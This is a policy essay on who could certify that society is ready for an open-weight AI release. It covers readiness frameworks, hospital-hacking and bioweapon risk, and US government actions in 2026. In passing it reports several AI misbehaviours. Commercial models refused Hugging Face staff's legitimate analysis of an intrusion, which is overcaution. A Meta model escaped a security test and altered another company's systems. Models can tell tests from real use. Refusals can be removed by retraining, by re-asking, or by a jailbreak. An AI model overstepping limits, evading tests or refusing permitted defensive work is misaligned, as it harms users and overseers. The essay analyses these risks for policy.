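# Who could certify that society is ready for the release of a capable open-weight AI model

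## What does it mean to certify that society is ready for an open-weight release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, publish them. Most of these companies hold back the training data and code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open source".

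Open weights let a small company adapt a strong model to its own trade, or a hospital run one without sending patient data elsewhere. They also make the same model available to people who want to break into computer networks or make a pathogen. Some developers and researchers therefore want the most capable models to stay closed until defences outside the model, such as patched software and screening of synthetic DNA orders, can cope with misuse.

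Somebody then has to judge that the defences are good enough. A readiness certificate would formalise that judgment. Before release, a named body would state that defences meet a specified standard for a specified model capability. The certificate would attest to societal readiness, which is the ability of those defences to keep harm from misuse at an accepted level.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

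A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards do not come with a downloaded model. The weights do retain the effects of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. But anyone who has the weights can continue training the model, and a few rounds on examples in which it complies will remove the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, notes that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the refusals and repost the model for everyone else to download.

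People can sometimes get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI staff got past this by asking again.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a user can still give the model the missing material through a search tool. A safeguard that an expert can remove may still deter a casual misuser. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the drawbacks and benefits of release mathematically, and finds that removable safeguards are worth having when the misuse they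 deter outweighs the hindrance to defenders and the benefits that users forgo. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that some models might enable acute misuse if released as open weights, even with safeguards.

No one can undo an open-weight release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere, and the developer cannot push a repair to those copies. Releasing too soon is therefore a harder mistake to correct than waiting too long, which loses some months of benefit but leaves the developer free to release the model later.

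Z.ai faced this choice in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered its GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners controlled access in the meantime. Z.ai set the length of the delay itself, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release.

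### Is the model safe, and is the world around it ready?

Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models, asks in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) both whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. Safety here depends on which harmful tasks the model can complete and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. Readiness depends on factors such as whether organisations that the developer does not run patch their systems early and notice attacks in progress.

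The company has methods for assessing the model, though they are imperfect. It also aims for the ecosystem to be ready, but has no way to measure whether it is. It lists how to measure readiness among its open questions, along with what evidence should justify moving from limited to wider access. Model evaluation can't measure readiness because it tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, not the ecosystem's defences.

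Developers often narrow the question about the model further, to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Thinking Machines released its Inkling models largely on this ground. The comparison is reasonable, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download one just as capable. But each release can raise the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each seem acceptable may together add a large risk, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises. Low marginal risk also doesn't show that society can cope with the baseline. A country's hospitals, for example, may already be unable to defend themselves against attacks that existing models and tools make possible.

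Tse and colleagues propose a single test that compares exposure with societal resilience. Exposure depends on the model's capability, the range of people who can access it and the settings in which they run it. Societal resilience is how much exposure a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience, so the same model can fall on either side depending on when and where it arrives. They attach no numbers to this, and recommend a holistic judgment over a separate test for each part. That may be the honest course for now, but it leaves a lot of discretion to whoever makes the judgment.

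### What getting ready consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) works out the idea of preparing society for a capability as a complement to restricting it. The paper describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Restrictions on models act on development and spread, while adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later steps.

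Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails tailored to each victim to get into a company's systems. Avoidance makes the attack harder to mount, for example by keeping staff names and contact details private. Defence makes the attack fail, for example by training staff to spot such emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the harm from a successful theft, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting false documents among the real ones. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the same scheme includes better detection of intrusions, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals.

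A hypothetical case shows how much such measures can affect the decision to release a model. Suppose criminals would use an open-weight model to attack 200 hospitals a year through a known flaw in their network equipment, and the accepted limit is five hospitals a year out of action for more than a day. In the first year, 70% of hospitals have not installed the patch, so 140 attacks succeed. Only a tenth of the victims can restore their systems within a day, which leaves 126 long outages, so the weights should stay private. A year later, only 5% of hospitals lack the patch, and four-fifths can restore their systems within a day. Ten attacks succeed, and two cause long outages. Release is now acceptable by the same standard, although the model has not changed.

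A real certifier would know none of the percentages in this example well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm is sparse. The certifier would also have to choose what to certify. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. A certifier could attest that hospitals have repaired this flaw, or that they would repair the next one in time, though the second assurance, while worth more, is much harder to check.

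### How long there is to get ready

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, looks at the same problem as a matter of time. The central idea of Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) is the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that once took a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A regime that tried to keep a fixed ability out of the wrong hands for ever would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective over time.

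Toner would rather use the interval to prepare, for example by hardening infrastructure or stockpiling protective equipment. Limited delays to open releases and earlier forecasts of what is coming both lengthen it. Toner does not promise that this will be enough, because the interval may end before the work is done if AI advances very fast or the work proves very hard.

Open-weight models now trail closed models at hacking by a matter of months. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months in October (*Open-weight models*, 2026), but the two groups used different tests, so this isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. Such a short lag limits what a certifier could achieve, because refusing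 a certificate to one developer holds a capability back only until another developer, perhaps in another country, releases a model that matches it.

Having months before a release also doesn't guarantee that defenders will be prepared. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, its most capable hacking model, so that they could repair their software first. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support such head starts but point out that many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff and money to turn access to a model into protection. Attackers can also use the time it takes to patch software. In work that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

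Not everyone accepts that holding models back makes anyone safer. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools and how fast. If that is right, withholding weights until society is ready would delay that readiness. Tse and colleagues partly agree that open release can strengthen resilience, provided that defences improve faster than attackers do. Giving vetted defenders the model first is a partial solution, but it mostly helps the defenders who are selected.

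The dispute is hard to settle while "ready" has no agreed meaning. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but he did so nervously and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

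### What would make the judgment a certificate

A certificate would have to make a claim specific enough to be proved false. It needs a standard, set in advance, for how much harm is acceptable and which defences must be in place. It also needs a named signatory, without whose signature the weights stay private. The signatory must stand to lose something, such as money, office or authority, if the judgment proves badly wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly calls for concrete, testable release criteria, and for accountability shared by developers, policymakers and experts. A certificate needs such criteria, but sharing the accountability is riskier because it may leave no one answerable for a mistake.

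Model evaluation lacks most of this. AISI's July study has a named author and exact measurements, but no verdict on whether a developer may release a model. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against set criteria, and it is usually signed. But it covers only the developer, so an audit of Z.ai could not show whether a water company has patched the software that runs its pumps.

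Relevant advice can still be non-binding. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), for example, advises developers to hold weights back until a staged release has gone on for a sufficient time without substantial harm, but it does not define a sufficient time. Z.ai did hold its weights back for two weeks, but it decided for itself that the delay was long enough, and it had an interest in publishing.

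Accountability will probably be the hardest of these to provide. It is still unclear who should answer when someone modifies an open-weight model and does harm with it, and a certifier would be one more party that might be held responsible. A certifier that fears blame has reason to refuse too often, because a wrong approval produces victims, while few people will notice the research left undone and the defenders left without a tool after a wrong refusal.

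Withdrawing a certificate after release would achieve nothing, even if the facts behind it changed. Toner raises the possibility that new techniques suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A careful certificate would therefore have to cover capabilities that people may later get out of the model, as well as those that testers found.

Several kinds of organisation might sign a readiness certificate. Governments have AI evaluation institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and sector agencies, each responsible for a single field such as cybersecurity or public health. Insurers might certify readiness through what they agree to cover. Standards bodies write criteria, and private auditors check against them. Some US bills would have government license such auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check AI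 developers. The last candidate is a panel that combines experts with people whom a wrong decision would hurt.

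## What would a certifier have to know, and in which fields?

Any of these bodies would have to take seven steps to get from a fact about a model to an estimate of harm that could support a certificate. The certifier establishes what capability the release makes available, what attack that capability enables and who is exposed to the attack. It then finds out which defences exist, how much of the exposed population they cover and how fast they respond. Finally, it estimates the remaining harm and compares it with the accepted level.

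When a forecast multiplies several estimates, their errors multiply too. In the hypothetical hospital case, the forecast of two long outages in the second year came from multiplying the number of attacks, the share of unpatched hospitals and the share of slow recoveries. If each true value could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, there could be anywhere from 0.25 to 16 outages, and the certifier could not tell whether the release met the limit of five.

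### Software flaws, with hospitals as the target

If a developer wants to publish a model that excels at finding flaws in software, testers already have reasonable methods for measuring that capability. In December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). The network imitated a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Open-weight models need a harsher test because users can keep training them. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the most capability a well-resourced user could get from the weights, and testing again whenever the developer changes the training or the tools the model can use.

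To shut down a hospital, an attacker has to find a flaw, choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection. The certifier has to judge which of these tasks has been holding attackers back. If criminals already know of more flaws than they have time to exploit, a model that finds more will change little. Cost also matters, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* quotes AISI's estimates that one long hacking run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices for using the model and exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting access to a target.

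Next, the certifier needs to know which hospitals run the vulnerable product. In October 2026 Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, but the vendor's name stayed secret (Bruce, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense while hospitals are still exposed, but the certifier would then rely on facts it could not publish, and outsiders could not check this part of its reasoning. The certifier also cannot treat hospitals as separate targets, because those that share an owner or a supplier may be disrupted together. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) lists industry consolidation among the causes of serious hacking risks, along with regulatory failures and tight budgets.

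The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists familiar defences: multi-factor authentication, regular checks for vulnerabilities, networks divided so that an infection in one part can be isolated, and backups kept offline. Guidance on using them against the newest models is still at an early stage. The Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, did not set up a work group to write defence playbooks for health organisations until August 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*).

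If 95% of a country's hospitals have installed a patch but the other 5% are all in one region, an attack could leave patients there with no working hospital nearby. A national average is therefore not enough. The certifier needs to know how long each hospital takes to install patches and whether its backups work, but hospitals have good reason to keep that information from attackers.

For the speed of response, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* supplies a usable piece of mathematics. Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries get a comparable model elsewhere, and before the public release. If both of these events arrive at random with constant rates, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

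μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute and τ is the length of the head start in years. The paper's baseline for λ is 0.95, meaning that adversaries need just over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2. A six-month head start then succeeds 52% of the time. A two-week head start, the length of Z.ai's delay, succeeds 7% of the time. Even with no public release at all, the figure only reaches 68%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

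The baseline is an illustration, and nobody has measured μ for hospitals. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the defenders of critical infrastructure. Its records could eventually supply repair times, but the announcement included none.

To estimate the remaining harm, the certifier needs clinicians who know what a day without records or scanners does to patients. It also needs to know what each hospital depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. Airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital that has restored its own systems may still be waiting for an outside laboratory.

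### Biological weapons

Judging whether a model helps people make biological weapons is harder at almost every step. Virologists would have to write the tests, and the certifier would have to keep the questions and results secret, since they could guide an attacker. The results may also be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. A certifier of open weights could not rely on safeguards that users can remove. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that people can combine a model with sensitive biological data, so a test of the model alone may understate what they could do with it.

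Whether help from a model leads to an attack depends on who wants to carry one out and whether they can get the materials and do the laboratory work. Intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence about intent. Past attacks are a poor guide because there have been so few. Even ten years without an attack after a release would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of attack as high as 26%.

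Almost everybody is exposed to a contagious pathogen, including people in countries that had no part in the certificate. The main defences are screening DNA orders, checking who the customers are, detecting outbreaks early, tracing and isolating cases, and stockpiling medicines and vaccines. Unlike a patch, which makes each hospital that installs it safer whatever the others do, DNA screening can be evaded through a single supplier that does not check. Screening 95% of orders may therefore stop far fewer than 95% of determined attackers. The US AI Action Plan, for example, requires only researchers with federal funding to use suppliers that screen.

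Speed matters more too, because the harm grows while defenders prepare. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, 6,400 will be infected a month later. A certifier would need to know how soon laboratories would detect an unusual illness and how long factories would take to produce a treatment or vaccine. It would also have to set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe and defend its estimate of that probability, with little chance of correcting the estimate from experience in time. For hospital outages, it could instead express the accepted harm as a yearly count and check it against the next year's records.

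For each step, the table below lists the required expertise and then the required data, most of which the certifier would have to get from private or government holders.

| Step | Software flaws and hospitals | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability released | Hackers and AI engineers; the weights before release | Virologists and AI engineers; the weights and secret test questions |
| Attack enabled | Threat analysts; police files and security firms' incident records | Laboratory scientists and intelligence analysts; classified assessments of groups seeking such weapons |
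| Who is exposed | Hospital IT specialists; vendors' customer lists and equipment inventories | Epidemiologists; detailed travel and immunity data |
| Defences that exist | Security engineers; unpublished flaws and network designs | Biosecurity specialists; DNA suppliers' screening methods |
| Coverage | Statisticians; patch status and backup tests for each hospital | Supply-chain specialists; suppliers' order volumes and customer checks |
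| Speed of response | Incident responders; repair and recovery times | Outbreak specialists and vaccine makers; stockpile contents and factory contracts |
| Harm that remains | Clinicians and hospital managers; records of harm to patients in past outages | Epidemiologists and emergency planners; unpublished results of government exercises |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work on resilience as inherently interdisciplinary, and a certifier would need staff from several fields. Hiring them is probably easier than getting data. A software vendor, a DNA supplier and an intelligence agency each have reasons to refuse a request for it, so the certifier would need either legal powers or an unusual degree of trust.

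### Fraud and chemical misuse

In principle, fraud is common enough to measure. A certifier could ask banks and telephone companies for case-level records, and ask fraud investigators which scams depend on cloned voices or on messages written for each victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-enabled scams are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Even good records might not show which model a criminal used. The report lists media literacy, labels on synthetic content and detection software among the defences. A certifier should give little credit to labels that depend on the model's developer because, as Tse and colleagues note, anyone running open weights can remove them.

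Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so the harm depends mainly on how much an attacker releases and who is nearby. The certifier would need chemists, toxicologists and emergency doctors, as well as suppliers' sales records and the location of antidotes. The available tests of models cover little of this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often testers succeed in getting help with chemical weapons from 54 models. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures matter less for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

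### How far researchers have measured readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method for the steps that concern society. It describes a country through indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for qualities that can't be measured directly. An assessor can fill them in from public statistics, expert questionnaires or officials' answers about their own country.

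The framework sorts indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or, for biological attacks, a shortage of hospital beds. Coping capacity covers what a society can draw on immediately after harm occurs, including incident response teams, patch adoption rates and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as security standards for infrastructure and screening of DNA orders.

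Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data for cyber, chemical and biological risks. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyberattack, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had held chemical or biological training in the past year. Some of the proxies were weak, such as using the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals.

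The exercise identified things that Australia could improve, including health stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce, but it could not show whether the country was ready. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score, and they had no definition of adequate resilience or comparable results for other countries. They call their choice of indicators indicative and the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment. They did not test whether countries that do well on the indicators suffer less harm from AI misuse, which is what a certifier would most want to know.

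Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer could adjust a model's safeguards to each country's preparedness. A company that hosts its own model can do that, but published weights reach every country at once. The certifier of an open-weight model would therefore have to decide whether its standard applies to its own country or to the least prepared one.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They examine how a company's decisions add to or reduce society's resilience, and define 16 indicators, such as whether someone can halt an agent quickly, whether the company discloses incidents and whether it compensates people for an agent's errors.

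A case study published in August 2026 drew 142 relevant passages from 21 public Microsoft documents, using a search for 306 keywords. Coverage was strongest where resilience fits the company's product strategy, as with identity controls for agents, capability tests and security products. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, incident disclosure and redress for people harmed. Microsoft's rules call for further review of models in the highest risk category but do not prohibit their deployment.

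The study measures what Microsoft discloses. Simons and colleagues did not check whether the company does what the documents describe, whether a second reader would code the passages the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. A certifier could adapt the method to software vendors, for example by asking how quickly each one repairs flaws, but would need access to internal records to rely on the answers.

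The evidence on defences is no stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". It considers some measures relatively mature, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, and others still nascent, such as software that detects AI-generated content. Its examples come from earlier hazards that did not involve AI. Some of the available figures on preparedness come from opinion surveys. In one that the report cites, the World Economic Forum asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their country was for attacks on critical infrastructure. A certifier could use the answers to see where confidence is low, but the respondents who are confident may be wrong.

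### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

A certifier would also have to take a position on a dispute that became public in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the security firm CrowdStrike responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks but argue that, because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. They add that many independent teams can find and repair flaws, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

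Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take several years in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open ones.

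An incident from the same month gives the letter some support. Hugging Face found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems, and its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the attack material as a request for help with hacking. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which recounts the case, notes that critical-infrastructure operators could keep a vetted model on their own systems without anyone publishing its weights. The case therefore shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but it doesn't show that everyone should have that model.

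The letter's argument also carries over poorly to biology, which its signatories do not discuss. A vendor can send a software fix to every customer at little cost, even if some are slow to install it, but a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before millions of people can receive it. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, the adaptation buffer would be much too short for the multi-year defence that Amodei describes. His premise about the attack is less secure, since he says only that capable models may enable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but a single study is weak evidence for either a refusal or an approval.

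Amodei wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer such questions. Testing could show whether a model gives real help with a dangerous virus, and a bad enough result might justify refusing a certificate. But it could not show how long a vaccine would take, because that depends on factories, clinical trials and regulators. Even if testing showed that a model wrote software repairs as well as it wrote attacks, it would not show whether hospitals had the staff to install them. Test results are also less dependable than they were, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

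*Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists what a release review would need to measure, including how soon sophisticated attackers could get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy. The review would also need to measure how much extra defensive work wide access produces and how often the safeguards on closed models block legitimate defenders. All of these depend on more than the model itself, and nobody has measured them.

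A certifier would have to run trials on the defenders. It could give a model to half of a group of similar hospitals and compare how quickly each half fixes the same security flaws. It could also send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many suppliers flag them. Rehearsing vaccine production would cost far more, and no exercise could fully reproduce the spread of a new pathogen, so the certifier would still have to rely partly on expert judgment to assess biological defenses.

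## Does any existing body have the authority to do this?

To keep a model's weights private, a certifier needs a mandate, meaning the legal authority and duty to decide whether they are released. Having the right experts and data is not enough. At present, the company that trained a model usually makes that decision.

### The developer's own decision

Thinking Machines gives a fairly detailed account of how it decided to release its two models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Some of its own tests checked what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with software tools. A further set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and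 audio. Inkling's results on all these tests were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had access to the models before release. Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules of behaviour. Handshake AI tested how the models responded to vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell a test from real use.

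Because users can train refusals away, the company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and put them through the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no more help with either than open-weight models that people could already download.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and added that defenders already face models at or above its level. But it offered no evidence of how well defenders are coping, and all four outside testers were asked to assess only the models.

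This is a defensible way to decide whether to release a model that trails the strongest ones available, and Thinking Machines expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier. But the company chose the tests, picked the testers and judged the results, and it mentions nobody who could have overruled it.

### A monitoring plan from 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open-weight releases. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. NTIA proposed that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting later models.

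For each risk, officials would keep a set of early-warning indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses. The indicators could be technical, such as a model's ability to use outside tools, or societal, such as how easily someone could get the physical materials for an attack. An agency could have used this scheme to track readiness. For example, it might have counted the DNA suppliers that do not screen orders and considered restricting models with strong biological skills while the count stayed above a set number.

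NTIA also wanted government to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. This is similar to Toner's adaptation buffer. NTIA warned that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model.

NTIA's plan did not provide for certification. Developers would not have needed permission while officials gathered evidence, and no named official would have declared the defences adequate. The government would have considered restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, which is not a test of readiness. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It mentioned export law and new legislation as possible grounds for restricting weights, but did not examine the legal authority in detail.

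Since then, the US government has acquired or proposed several other ways to influence releases. The relevant questions are whether each one covers open-weight models, requires anyone using it to assess defences outside the model, and can stop a release.

### The executive order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on how well they do in classified tests of hacking ability.

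Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. They can also give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. An agency that wanted to require a readiness certificate would therefore need another source of authority.

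The order also deals with outside defences, but it doesn't require them to be in place before a model's review can finish. It directs officials to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get, and it creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. The NSA could still find that a model is exceptionally good at attacking hospital networks without anyone having to assess how many hospitals could withstand it. The review also doesn't cover biology, where preparation takes longest.

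### The August framework and its exemption for open weights

The text of the order does not exclude open-weight models, but the framework that implements it reportedly does. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through the framework with staff from the large technology companies. Three people familiar with the policy then said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

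Accounts of the exemption differ slightly. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption covers open-weight models made by US companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, the review covers only closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and an exempt open-weight model might be reviewed later if its capabilities jumped. On either account, the review seems to leave out Chinese open-weight models too. Outsiders can't check these accounts against the framework itself, because the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

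MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which had been fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to spare open models from review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a misconfigured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and it would be odd if that excused the new version from the scrutiny a closed model gets.

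Reviewers can test what an open model is capable of once its safeguards are gone, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example through fine-tuning. That is not very convincing, because a company that hosts its model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

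People disagree about how voluntary the framework is. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that declines to take part risks export controls or some other intervention. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system, which would require developers to get approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the White House may already have something close to a veto over the leading closed American models. That would still not be a mandate to certify, because officials have published no standard and have no known duty to decide by a given date, and a company that gives way to an informal threat gets no signed decision it could challenge.

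A separate accord has similar limits. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a set of safety commitments with the White House. In December they agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the main Chinese publishers of open weights signed. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but such a board would need its own legal powers to refuse a release.

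### Export controls and the Fable 5 directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could take a model off the market without a licensing law. It sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the company had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time.

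The government acted after an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way round the model's refusals, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic objected that the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5 later that month. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026).

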